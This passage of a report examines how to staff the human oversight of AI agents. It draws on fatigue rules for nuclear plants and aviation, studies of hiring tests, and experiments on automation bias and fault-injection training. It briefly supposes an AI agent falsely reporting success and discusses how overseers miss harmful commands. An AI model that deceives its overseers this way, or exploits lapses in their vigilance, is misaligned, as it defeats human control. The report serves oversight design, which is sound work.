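A plant can exceed the limits by granting a waiver. Under the January 2025 text that FindLaw reproduces, a shift manager or senior site manager must decide that the extra work is necessary to prevent or mitigate a condition adverse to safety, or to maintain security. A trained supervisor must then assess the worker face to face, no more than four hours before the work starts. The supervisor considers at least the past 14 days of work, the time of day and whether a tired person's mistake could affect an important safety function. The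 plant must record its reasons. The limits do not apply during a declared emergency.

The 14-day look-back is a sensible answer to Van Dongen's finding, because the supervisor does not have to rely on how the worker looks and feels that evening. The necessity test is also strict, since it does not allow a waiver for the sake of finishing on schedule, which is probably the most common reason an AI company would want one.

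Workers can also declare themselves too tired to do the job safely. If someone working under a waiver, or being considered for one, does so, the plant must take them off the job at once unless another rule requires the post to stay filled. In that case, it must find a replacement. The plant then carries out a fatigue assessment. It must also carry one out when somebody notices that a worker is not alert, and after certain accidents and other events. The assessor may not conclude that a worker is fit merely because their hours were within the limits.

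These measures let a tired worker step down, but they depend on somebody noticing the fatigue and speaking up. At the Peach Bottom plant, operators slept on duty and their colleagues did not stop them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down in 1987 because of the sleeping.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Rules for US passenger airline pilots, known as Part 117, give more weight to the time of day. A pilot in a two-person crew may be on duty for up to 14 hours if duty begins in the morning, but only nine if it begins between midnight and 4 a.m. The limit also falls as the number of flights rises. Duty can last up to 19 hours if the aircraft carries extra pilots and has a good place to sleep. Airlines can normally schedule at most three duty periods in a row that overlap the hours from 2 a.m. to 6 a.m., or five if pilots get a chance to rest during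 each night.

| | Nuclear plant workers | Airline pilots (two-person crew) | Air traffic controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest duty | 16 hours in any 24 | 9 to 14 hours, depending on start time and number of flights | 10 consecutive hours |
| Rest between duties | 10 hours, sometimes 8 | 10 hours, with 8 free for sleep | 10 hours; 12 before and after a midnight shift |
| Weekly limit | 72 hours | 60 duty hours | No separate total in the federal regulation |
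| Longer break | 34 hours in any 9 days | 30 hours in any 7 days | 24 hours in every 7 days |

The pilots' rule fits the accident data better than the nuclear one because it shortens duty at the times when risk is highest. But it still relies partly on self-judgement, as each pilot must affirm before a flight that they are fit for duty. It also exempts cargo airlines, because the FAA judged the cost of including them too high for the benefit.

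The FAA raised controllers' minimum rest between shifts from eight hours to nine in 2011, after several controllers fell asleep on duty. Many controllers worked five-shift schedules that started with evening shifts, moved earlier through the week, and ended with a midnight shift just hours after a day shift. In 2024 a panel of three sleep scientists, including Rosekind, recommended longer breaks. The FAA and the controllers' union then agreed on 10 hours between shifts and 12 before and after a midnight shift, starting with the 2025 schedules. Controllers also have to commute and eat during their time off, so even a 10-hour break seldom allows a full eight hours of sleep.

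### The 2011 dispute over days off

The nuclear industry objected to the minimum days off soon after they took effect. In 2010 its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked to replace them with an average of 54 hours a week over a calendar quarter. It argued that the days-off rule was complicated and prevented useful practices, such as keeping a work crew together. Erik Erb, a nuclear security officer, also petitioned for fewer compulsory days off, and 91 colleagues endorsed his petition.

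The NRC responded by allowing a 54-hour average over a much shorter period of six weeks. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, records the arguments over this change. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, supported it because it applied one limit to everyone. Larry Lawson, a reactor operator, objected most strongly. He said that the days-off rule had been meant to make companies hire enough people, that they had not done so, and that the new option would remove the incentive. He also calculated that a worker could get only one day off in 17 days.

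The NRC conceded that the 54-hour option allowed schedules "that could result in cumulative fatigue" but thought them unlikely, because a worker who did several 72-hour weeks would then have to work very little, and the plant would struggle to fill the empty shifts. The agency also required the six-week period to move forward one week at a time. With fixed six-week blocks, a plant could schedule a worker for 36, 36, 48, 60, 72 and 72 hours, then for 72, 72, 60, 48, 36 and 36. Each block averages 54 hours a week, but the worker does four 72-hour weeks in a row. Under the moving average, this schedule breaks the rule because the third to eighth weeks average 66 hours.

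Any AI company that sets an average limit should copy that safeguard. Lawson's point about staffing is harder to answer. The NRC replied that it requires plants to control fatigue but does not tell them how. That is true, but a limit on average hours protects workers only if there are enough of them, and a small AI safety team may have very few people who can do the job.

Mark Callahan, another commenter, made the opposite complaint, arguing that a compulsory day off in a run of night shifts disrupts workers' sleep just as they have adjusted, and that they would do better to stay on nights for the whole job. Folkard and Tucker's figures count against this, since risk rose over the first four nights instead of falling as people adapted. But the figures do not show what happens after two or three weeks of nights, and Callahan may be right about some workers.

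### Four exemptions at Palisades

Nuclear plants may schedule longer hours during an outage, when the reactor is shut down for refuelling or repairs. For the first 60 days, they must give operators only three days off in every 15. On 12-hour shifts, that allows about 67 hours a week, compared with the usual average of 54. Maintenance workers must get only one day off in seven. The daily and weekly maximums and the rest breaks still apply.

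At Palisades, a nuclear plant in Michigan, this temporary relaxation has been renewed more than once. The plant was meant to close permanently in 2022, but its owner is restarting it, and in August 2025 it entered an outage that lasted far longer than 60 days. NRC approved a first 60-day exemption from the normal limits in October 2025 and a second that began on 6 January 2026, four days after the first had ended. The request for a third, described in the Federal Register (2026), covered only maintenance, radiation protection and chemistry staff. Counting the original outage, the relaxed limits were available to at least some workers on 240 of the 282 days up to 2 June 2026.

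The company then asked for a fourth exemption with no fixed end date. NRC's *Palisades Energy, LLC; Palisades Nuclear Plant; Exemption* (2026), issued on 18 June, lets the company use the outage limits until nine days before workers load fuel into the reactor, which the company expected them to do in September. It again includes operators and the fire brigade.

The company argued that normal limits would mean more handovers and would take experienced people off critical work. It also said that flexible schedules help manage cumulative fatigue. NRC staff disagreed with the claim about fatigue and noted that repeated exemptions are not common practice. They added that the company's three main commitments, including obeying the maximum hours and having supervisors look for signs of fatigue, were already required.

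The staff approved the request anyway because an accident would do less harm. There was no fuel in the reactor, and the used fuel in the storage pool had been cooling for at least four years. Using figures for a larger plant, they put the yearly chance of such fuel becoming uncovered at about six in ten million. This is a reasonable way to set a limit, because the same tired mistake matters more when the reactor is running. But the staff also acknowledged that restoration work can introduce hidden defects that cause trouble later. A tired person who sets up an AI agent's sandbox badly on Friday creates a similar delayed risk for the people who run the test on Monday.

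### The June 2026 proposal

The NRC proposed wider changes to its fatigue rules on 23 June 2026 as part of a large overhaul of security regulations, which it undertook in response to a presidential order. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would leave the ordinary limits in place but add an exception for "sequestration events", in which staff have to stay at the plant because of something like a severe storm or an epidemic. For up to 60 days, the plant could follow looser limits:

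- 16 hours of work in any 24 and 86 hours in any seven days
- a 10-hour break between shifts
- up to 14 consecutive days of 12-hour shifts
- at least six days off in any 30

Six days off in 30 is the same ratio as the outage rule for operators, so the long-run total would also be about 67 hours a week. But the working days could be consecutive, and there would no longer be a 34-hour break in every nine days or a limit of 26 hours of work in 48.

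Plants would also stop sending the NRC annual reports on waivers and fatigue, though they would keep the records for inspectors. Supervisors at existing plants could assess a worker for fatigue by video, as the rules already allow for some newer reactor designs, as long as a trained person is in the room with the worker.

The argument for the exception is that a plant needs people to run it even if replacement crews can't reach it. The limits follow those the NRC allowed during the COVID-19 pandemic, and setting them in advance means plants don't have to request exemptions during a crisis. The NRC says the annual reports have shown few waivers since 2009, and that the number has fallen over time. Pillsbury, a law firm that advises the industry, calls the changes a possible "win-win" that would cut paperwork and make checks more effective.

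Critics have concentrated on other parts of the overhaul. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists says the overhaul weakens protection against terrorism and is meant to save reactor owners money. The sleep research suggests a more specific objection. Fourteen days is also how long Van Dongen's volunteers spent on short sleep, and they got steadily worse without realising it. Sequestered workers don't commute, so they could sleep eight hours if the plant provides quiet, dark rooms, but the proposed limits leave each plant to work out how to ensure this.

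Ending the reports seems harder to defend. A low number of waivers shows that plants rarely asked to exceed the limits, but it doesn't show that workers were alert. The NRC also bases its own argument on that number, and without the reports outsiders could no longer see whether it had started to rise.

The proposal does not appear to be final as of early December 2026. In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed 23 November as the date for the final rule. A May timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gave 11 January 2027 instead, and in July the NRC extended the public comment period. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the presidential order.

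### Why the rules count hours and not minutes

An operator could obey every limit in the nuclear rule and still stare at one display for 12 hours, partly because the rule is meant to ensure that people get enough sleep. The vigilance decrement is a separate problem that can set in within half an hour, even in someone who slept well. Changing tasks every half-hour does nothing for a person who has slept four hours a night all week.

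Limits on hours are also easier to enforce than limits on continuous attention. Before 2008 the NRC relied on broad requirements and non-binding guidance, which it found hard to enforce because they did not define fatigue or specify how to measure it. An inspector can check a timesheet months later, but there is no similar record of how long an operator paid attention, since someone sitting at a panel may not be watching it.

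The work is also more varied than Mackworth's task. Reactor operators take readings, run tests and talk to colleagues, and pilots have checklists, radio calls and another pilot beside them. Regulators tend to limit unbroken monitoring in jobs that consist of little else. European airport screeners have a 20-minute limit, and some self-driving car companies set breaks for safety drivers. The UK's scheme for air traffic controllers limits their shifts and also requires breaks totalling 30 minutes for every two hours of operational duty.

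Watching an agent's log for a whole shift is more like a screener's job than a reactor operator's, but an overseer may have to do it through the night, as operators do. A company that copied only the nuclear limits would leave the overseer at the screen for far too long. The screeners' rotation would shorten each stint, but on its own it could bring the same exhausted person back every half-hour until morning.

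## Hiring studies: which tests predict good monitoring

Limits on working hours and session length apply equally to every overseer, but some people monitor much better than others. In the airport trial of longer sessions, detection depended far more on the individual screener than on how long they had been working. Hiring people who monitor well should therefore help, if an employer can identify them before they start work.

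### How researchers validate a selection test

Researchers validate a test by comparing people's scores with a measure of their job performance. In a predictive study, they test applicants and measure the performance of those who are hired after they have worked for a while. In a concurrent study, they test people who already have the job, which is quicker. Both produce a validity coefficient, r, the correlation between test scores and performance. An r of 0 means the test predicts performance no better than chance, and an r of 1 means it predicts performance perfectly.

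In its material on a test for air traffic controllers, the FAA describes validity as the slope of the line linking test scores to average performance. If the validity (r) is .30, applicants who score one standard deviation above the mean will perform, on average, 0.30 standard deviations above the mean. Of two applicants chosen at random, the one with the higher score will be the better performer about 60% of the time, or 67% if r is .50. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so even with a test that psychologists consider good, the lower scorer is often the better performer.

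Observed correlations are usually too low, partly because measures of performance contain error. Two supervisors often rate the same person differently, and no test can predict the random part of a rating. Researchers correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the rating's reliability. With a reliability of .60, an observed correlation of .24 becomes .31.

The other problem, range restriction, arises because only the people an employer hires ever get a job score. If they all did well on the test, their scores differ little, and small differences predict little. When an employer hires strictly by test score, the correlation among those hired is:

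r(hired) = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the validity among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of test scores among those hired divided by the standard deviation among all applicants.

Suppose a test has a validity of .30 and a company hires the 30% of applicants who score highest. The spread of their scores is about half that of all applicants (u = 0.51), so a study of the new staff would find a correlation of only .16. Applying the formula in reverse recovers the original .30.

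Now suppose another company hired its staff by an unrelated method and gave them the test afterwards. The hiring method did not narrow the range of their scores, so the study's correlation of .30 needs no correction. If a researcher applies the first company's correction anyway, the estimate rises to .52.

### The 1998 estimates and the 2022 revision

For more than two decades, the standard figures came from Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), which summarized 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing staff. Schmidt and Hunter singled out cognitive ability tests, which measure general reasoning and learning ability, because they had a validity of .51, were cheap and worked for applicants with no experience.

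In 2022 Paul Sackett and his co-authors argued that the mistake in the example above was widespread in earlier research. About 80% of validity studies are concurrent, but researchers took their corrections mostly from predictive studies, where the range of scores is much narrower. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets the old and new estimates side by side. Some of the differences also reflect newer data.

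| | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end of the 2022 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work samples | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 | .13 |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same planned questions. In a work sample, applicants do part of the job. In about one setting in ten, a method's validity would fall below the value in the last column. An employer who runs a careless structured interview could easily do worse than one who uses a decent knowledge test.

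The estimate for cognitive ability has since fallen again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* pooled 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and found an average validity of .16 before corrections and .22 after.

The methods with the highest validity in the revision are all specific to the job. Years of experience, which many job advertisements ask for, had a validity of only .07. Combining methods matters more than finding the best one. Sackett and colleagues calculated that six methods together reach a validity of .61, and that leaving out the cognitive test lowers this only to .56. On the older estimates, leaving it out would have lowered validity from .66 to .46.

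### Replies to the revision

In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) reply that current employees also have a narrowed range of scores, because employers dismiss weak staff and promote strong ones. Most of the older data on cognitive ability came from one US government test battery, whose manual gives the spread of scores in each sample. Ones and Viswesvaran say these figures justify the original correction and that Sackett's team should have used them.

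Sackett's side replies in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that researchers should correct for range restriction when they know how the applicants scored, but that most studies do not record this. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* identifies a premise on which the disagreement depends heavily: the method an employer originally used to hire people seldom correlates strongly with the test under study. If that is right, the range of scores among current staff is nearly normal and a large correction does harm.

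Later evidence gives Sackett some support. *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) analysed 649 validity coefficients from several decades and found that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike, apparently because employers now filter by degree. Researchers who compare staff with the national population therefore correct too much for range restriction, and in about 75% of cases the proper correction is now minimal.

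*It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* raises a different objection, that the revision ignores job complexity. In the data Schmidt and Hunter used, cognitive tests had a validity of .58 for professional and managerial jobs but .23 for completely unskilled ones.

In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes give the most useful reply for AI tests, objecting to the reliance on supervisors' ratings. In the studies they cite, tests of quantitative reasoning had an uncorrected correlation of .20 with supervisors' ratings but .47 with performance in work simulations. A supervisor's rating reflects how helpful and pleasant someone is as well as how well they do the task. Sackett and colleagues point out that people give their best effort in a short observed exercise, while a rating reflects what they do on an ordinary day.

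Recognising a harmful command is a reasoning task, so the simulation figure is probably the better guide to that part of an overseer's job. Staying attentive through a quiet night depends more on how hard someone works on an ordinary day. Most applicants to an AI safety team will already have demanding degrees, so, given Steel and Fariborzi's finding, a general reasoning test may not separate them very well.

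The argument continues, and several of the critics jointly wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025). But employers can choose overseers before the argument is settled, because both sides agree that structured interviews and tests of job knowledge work reasonably well.

### Pilots: good predictions of who finishes training

Psychologists have studied pilot selection for about a century, mostly to predict who will get through flight training. *Best Practices in Pilot Selection* (Broach, Schroeder and Gildea, 2019), a review for the FAA, reports the main results of two meta-analyses from the 1990s. Monica Martinussen found that batteries combining cognitive and coordination tests had an average validity of about .31, or .37 after a correction for recording performance only as pass or fail. Personality tests had a validity of only .14. David Hunter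 and Eugene Burke also found that personality questionnaires predicted performance less well than cognitive tests, coordination tests and questions about a candidate's background.

Most of this research concerned military pilots. Passing flight training also shows only that someone can fly to a minimum standard, and says little about whether they will notice a faulty autopilot ten years later. Broach and colleagues found that researchers had given little attention to measuring working pilots' performance. An exception is a study of the German assessment centre that Lufthansa uses, where trained observers watch candidates solve problems together. After correction for range restriction, the observers' scores correlated .27 to .36 with ratings from the candidates' peers.

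Lufthansa selects strictly. About 11% of one group of 305 applicants to its training programme passed all five stages. Many other airlines and flight schools screen lightly and drop weaker trainees during training. Strict selection makes it harder to study which tests predict performance, because everyone admitted is good. Lager (2026), in *Expert Judgement as Integrative Signal in Multi-Stage Operational Selection*, found that individual tests predicted little among admitted trainee pilots, and thought the trainees' narrow range and generally high grades might be part of the reason.

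All ten test batteries that Broach and colleagues compared in detail include a test of attention or vigilance, which shows that test designers think attention matters. It is hard to tell how much the attention tests contribute, because researchers usually report validity for the whole battery or for success in training.

### Air traffic controllers: a rare test of job performance

The FAA has done more to measure the job itself. From 1976 to 1992 it chose controllers with a written test followed by a nine-week course at its academy, where trainees handled simulated traffic. Scores on the written test correlated .30 with progress in later field training, and scores in the course correlated .44. Although this long work sample was the better predictor, the FAA dropped the course, largely because of the cost to the agency and to applicants.

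Its replacement was a computerised battery called AT-SAT, whose eight parts included arithmetic, reading dials, scanning a display and directing simulated aircraft. In the validation study, 1,029 working controllers took the battery, and researchers compared their scores with a combination of supervisors' ratings and results on a computer exercise. In the exercise, controllers watched traffic develop and chose the best response from options that experts had already graded. The correlation was .51, or .76 after corrections for range restriction and unreliable measures.

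The corrected correlation looks too high to use as a forecast. The study was concurrent, so it is open to the criticism Sackett's team later made, although earlier tests of similar abilities had narrowed the controllers' range of scores somewhat. The computer exercise also resembled parts of the test battery, which may have raised the correlation.

Results from actual hiring were much weaker. In 2013 FAA researchers reported on 1,950 controllers who joined between 2007 and 2009. AT-SAT scores correlated only .13 with whether they became fully certified at their first facility, or .19 after correction. The comparison with .51 isn't exact, because the later study measured success in training rather than skill at the job, and the FAA had by then changed how it weighted the eight parts. Even so, an employer who had relied on the .76 figure would have expected much better predictions than the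 test gave.

Burgoyne (2025) studied tests of attention control, the ability to stay focused on a goal and resist distraction. Among student air traffic controllers in the US military, these tests explained 9.1% of the variation in academic performance that other measures did not, compared with 5.2% for the standard military entrance test. This is encouraging for selecting people to do monitoring work, though the students' grades measured learning rather than monitoring.

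### Nuclear operators: aptitude tests and medical standards

Many US power companies choose trainee operators with the Plant Operator Selection System, a set of tests from the Edison Electric Institute, the industry's trade association. The tests cover skills such as reading comprehension, mathematics, mechanical understanding and spatial ability, which should help a trainee learn how a plant works and pass the licence exam. None of the tests requires the applicant to watch something for a long time. Researchers have published far less about how well these tests predict performance than about how well tests for pilots and air traffic controllers do.

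Federal licensing rules also require reactor operators to be free of health problems likely to cause mistakes that endanger the public. A physician examines them when they apply and every two years afterwards. The American Nuclear Society's standard, which physicians use as a guide, covers matters such as eyesight, hearing and conditions that could suddenly incapacitate someone.

The NRC can grant a licence with conditions instead of refusing it. For example, it may allow an operator with a heart condition to work only when another qualified person is present. This is fair and keeps experienced people in the job, and an AI company could do the same.

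Medical examinations screen out a few people who could not do the work safely, but they do not rank the rest. The operators who slept on duty at Peach Bottom held licences, so they had met the medical standard. For overseers who work nights, an untreated sleep disorder is probably more relevant than most conditions on a general medical form.

### Choosing people who stay attentive

Psychologists have tried for decades to find out what kind of person monitors well. In 1992 Harry Koelega reviewed 30 years of experiments on extraversion and vigilance and found that introverts, who might be expected to tolerate monotony better, had at best a small and inconsistent advantage. An employer who rejected outgoing applicants on this evidence would lose good people for almost no benefit.

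Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, has a better record. Nash Unsworth and colleagues reported in 2010 that people who scored lower on working memory and reasoning had more lapses (very slow responses) on a simple watching task. The link makes sense for overseers, who must remember what an agent may do while reading what it has done. But this was a short laboratory task, so it cannot show who will still be reading carefully in the sixth hour.

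An alternative is to give applicants a short watch and see how they do. In a 2014 study, Gerald Matthews, Joel Warm and colleagues used a brief set of attention tasks to predict performance on a longer simulated military watch. People's results and reactions during the short tasks helped to predict who would do well later, though far from perfectly. One useful predictor was how engaged people felt during the tasks, which a general personality questionnaire would not measure.

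A short test works best if it resembles the job. In the 1970s Parasuraman gave the same people different vigilance tasks and found that doing well on one tended to go with doing well on another only if the two made similar demands. Someone who is good at noticing a faint light may be no better than average at comparing a series of signals with a remembered standard. An employer should therefore test overseers with a log in which a few commands break a stated rule, rather than with a generic test of reaction time.

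Airport security offers some evidence that this approach works. Researchers led by Adrian Schwaninger developed a test of how well people recognise objects in X-ray images. It requires no previous training. At one airport, screeners hired using the test later detected more prohibited items than colleagues hired without it. Applicants were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The test also does not identify people who will stay attentive, because it measures only recognition.

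Tolerance of sleep loss is a separate, stable trait. In 2004 Van Dongen and colleagues kept 21 healthy adults awake for 36 hours on three occasions, at least two weeks apart. People who coped badly the first time tended to cope badly again. Stable differences between individuals accounted for 68% to 92% of the variation in impairment, depending on the measure. Someone could therefore do well on a monitoring test in the morning and still be a poor choice for a night shift.

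An employer could test applicants for this only by keeping them awake, which would be expensive and hard to justify. Employers might also be tempted to use the results as an excuse to give longer night shifts to those who cope well. They would do better to watch how current staff perform on night shifts and move those who struggle to day work.

### How many more competent overseers a test yields

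In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that employers can use to estimate what share of new staff will be good at the job. The estimate depends on the test's validity coefficient, the share of all applicants who would be good at the job, and the selection ratio, which is the share of applicants the employer hires.

Suppose a company needs 20 overseers and half of all applicants would be competent. If it hires at random, it can expect 10 competent overseers. The table below shows what happens if it instead takes the highest scorers on a test, first with 29 applicants and then with 200.

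| | 29 applicants (hires about 70%) | 200 applicants (hires 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10 of 20 competent | 10 of 20 competent |
| Test with validity .30 | 11 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Test with validity .50 | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The modest test gains the company one competent overseer when 29 people apply and four when 200 apply. A modest test with many applicants beats an excellent test with few, so advertising the job more widely may do more good than improving the test. Schmidt and Hunter estimate that employers typically hire 30% to 70% of applicants, so few can be as selective as Lufthansa.

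The benefit of testing also depends on the share of applicants who would be competent. If 90% would be, the modest test raises the expected number of competent hires from 18 to about 19 even with 200 applicants, which hardly seems worth the trouble. If only 10% would be, it raises the number from two to about four, but the other 16 or so hires still cannot do the job. Recognising misconduct by an AI agent may be a skill this rare, in which case selection cannot replace training.

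The calculation treats competence as pass-or-fail. It also assumes that the best applicants accept their offers, but they often decline.

### Unequal pass rates, small teams and a missing yardstick

Some of the most useful tests also exclude members of some groups more often than others, which lawyers call adverse impact. In the figures Sackett and colleagues collected, the average gap between white and Black test-takers in the United States was 0.79 standard deviations for cognitive ability tests, 0.67 for work samples, 0.54 for job knowledge tests and 0.23 for structured interviews.

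Suppose an employer sets a cognitive test's pass mark so that 30% of white applicants pass. With a gap of 0.79 standard deviations, only about 9% of Black applicants would pass. If the employer used the interview instead, with its gap of 0.23 and the same 30% pass rate for white applicants, about 23% of Black applicants would pass. A long-standing US rule of thumb treats a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a warning sign, so even the interview would fall slightly below that threshold.

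AT-SAT had the same difficulty, with women, African Americans and Hispanics scoring lower on average than white men. The researchers concluded that the battery was still fair, because it was equally valid for all groups and the differences in scores matched differences in measured performance. The FAA nevertheless changed the weights to reduce the gaps. An AI company has an easier option in the structured interview, which has the highest average validity and the smallest gap of the four methods in the revised estimates.

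A company can't safely rely on a validity figure from a different job. Broach and colleagues warn that US employers who defend a test with adverse impact by citing studies from elsewhere have fared badly in court, particularly when they had not analysed their own job. A job analysis lists what people in the job do and which abilities the work requires. For overseers, it would have to treat approving commands, watching live runs, reviewing records and stopping tests as separate tasks, because a person may be good at one and poor at another.

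Small teams make validation studies hard to run. Suppose a test's true validity is .30 and a company tries it on its 20 overseers. By chance alone, the study's estimate could plausibly fall anywhere from −.16 to .66. With 50 people, the range would still be .02 to .53. The FAA had more than a thousand controllers to study, but several AI developers and government institutes would need to pool their results to reach even a few hundred overseers.

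Hiring studies also need an agreed measure of good performance, and none exists for people who oversee AI agents. Real misconduct by an agent is so rare that most overseers will never have caught or missed a case. Supervisors' ratings would be easy to collect, but a supervisor who has never seen an overseer face a real problem can judge little beyond punctuality and manner. The number of runs an overseer stops is also a poor measure, because treating a high number as good would reward needless alarms and treating a low number as good would reward silence.

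The controllers' computer exercise is a more promising model. Experts could take logs from past tests, plant known problems in some of them, and agree in advance which actions an overseer should approve, question or stop. Each overseer's hits and false alarms would then measure their sensitivity and criterion. Overseers would still know they were being tested, so planting similar problems in the logs of ordinary shifts, without telling them when, would come closer to measuring the job.

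## Experiments on training people to catch failures

A good selection test can find people who learn quickly and pay attention, but few applicants will have seen an AI agent misbehave. Fault-injection training can give them that experience. Instructors introduce failures so that trainees learn to notice and handle them.

### Meeting failures and being warned about them

In 2008 the psychologists Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether people need to experience an automation failure or only need a warning. Their 24 volunteers ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. They could check each diagnosis against the system's own readings before acting on it. During training, the researchers exposed some volunteers to a few false diagnoses and only told the others that the aid might fail.

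The volunteers who had encountered false diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly. The researchers concluded that this training reduces the risk of commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, but may not eliminate it. But the same team noted in a 2006 report on this kind of training that trainees checked the system no more than anyone else while the aid was reporting no fault.

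In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied training with a diagnostic aid that sometimes misses faults. Volunteers worked with a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the volunteers, while it reported every fault for the rest. The researchers told both groups that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

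When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the volunteers who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had met silent faults in training. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, about three-quarters of the volunteers followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with silent faults had taught people to look only for those. Similarly, an overseer who has practised catching what an automatic monitor misses may still believe an agent's false report of success, so training needs examples of both.

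The advantage also disappeared quickly. When the aid missed another fault, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the trained group failed to notice. The warned group had apparently learned as much from one failure on the job as the trained group had from training. Training still matters in a high-stakes test, because the first failure may cause the damage. But the experiment analysed only 23 students, and it tested them on the day they trained, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts for weeks.

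A larger experiment suggests that the effect lasts at least a couple of hours. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students work with a similar aid. For half of them, the aid gave a false diagnosis at the start of the work session. When it gave another false diagnosis at the end, up to two hours later, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen only correct advice. In the longer sessions, students' trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they still checked its diagnoses almost completely. Because the early failure came during work rather than training, the result also supports showing overseers an occasional failure during their shifts.

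Four of the 11 students who followed the final false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed but could not correctly recall what they had seen, so telling them to check more would not have helped. Bainbridge had similarly noticed operators writing down numbers without taking them in. An instructor could ask trainees to explain what a command will change before they approve it, though these experiments did not test that.

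All 88 students had also learned to diagnose faults by hand and passed a 45-minute test before they were introduced to the aid. They could therefore recognise a false diagnosis if they checked it properly. Practice with failures may help an overseer much less if they cannot tell a harmful command from a sound one.

### Lectures on complacency and practice in paying attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for evidence. The review finds the bias in experts as well as novices. Reichenbach's result is consistent with the conclusion about training, because some people still made the error after the drop from 20% to 5%.

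The evidence is weaker for training that explains automation bias without letting people experience a failure. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that teaching students about the bias reduced commission errors but did not help them notice problems that the automation had failed to report. A year later, Mosier's team tried similar training with professional aircrews and found no effect. An AI company can easily add a slide about complacency to its training, but it shouldn't rely on that slide to protect against automation bias.

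Some researchers have tried to train attention directly. In 2015 Amishi Jha and colleagues studied US soldiers preparing for deployment, some of whom took an eight-hour mindfulness course over eight weeks. One version of the course emphasised exercises in noticing when the mind has wandered, and the other emphasised talks about stress and resilience. Soldiers who took the first version did better on a test of sustained attention than those who took the second or had no course. However, the study compared existing military groups, which may have differed in other ways, and the attention test was short. Nobody has shown that such a course helps a person catch a bad command in the fifth hour of a shift. It is also unlikely to help people notice the effects of lost sleep, which Van Dongen's volunteers largely missed.

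### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Airline pilots practise emergencies far more than most people who watch machines, but their practice can be too predictable. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment in which Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as they had been in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms.

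Casner's explanation is that in a drill "people know exactly what's coming and when". A pilot who expects an engine failure on take-off only has to carry out the engine-failure procedure. In a real failure, the pilot first has to work out what has gone wrong. The drill therefore gives pilots practice in responding to a failure but very little in recognising one, and Geven thinks people have to learn that skill separately.

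Surprise can also keep people from following a procedure they know. In an FAA study, *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, airline pilots faced an unexpected stall, in which the wings lose lift. Fewer than a quarter strictly followed the recovery procedure they had been briefed on. Being startled also seems to slow thinking. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, a 2026 simulator study, pilots who were more startled by an event responded more slowly to a secondary task, but this did not hold when the researchers compared whole scenarios.

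Casner recommended varying the drills and sometimes taking pilots by surprise. Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested that advice in 2018 with 20 airline pilots, who flew a simulated light aircraft that few of them knew well. Each pilot practised 14 short runs with an engine or rudder failure. Ten knew in advance what would fail and repeated the same run several times before moving on. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the order and varied the wind, the timing and often the side of the failure. At the start of each pair of runs, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong.

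The pilots then flew a circuit in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Some had responded by adding power, which made the problem worse.

Landman and colleagues think that varied practice forces people to work out what is happening, so they learn the principle behind a failure as well as the steps for one version of it. The pilots with varied practice took longer to identify failures during training, so an instructor who judged the two courses by how smoothly the sessions went might choose the wrong one.

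When the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a problem neither group had practised, the groups performed about equally well. The experiment was small, and the test came soon after about half an hour of practice. It supports varying the form of a known failure in training, but it gives no reason to think that this makes people better at handling unexpected problems in general.

### How fast skills fade

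In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles on how well people retain skills they do not use. The loss was tiny within a day of training, but after more than a year it averaged 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person then performed worse than about 92% of people had at the end of training. Skills faded faster for mental tasks than for physical ones, and faster for tasks that demand accuracy than for those that demand speed.

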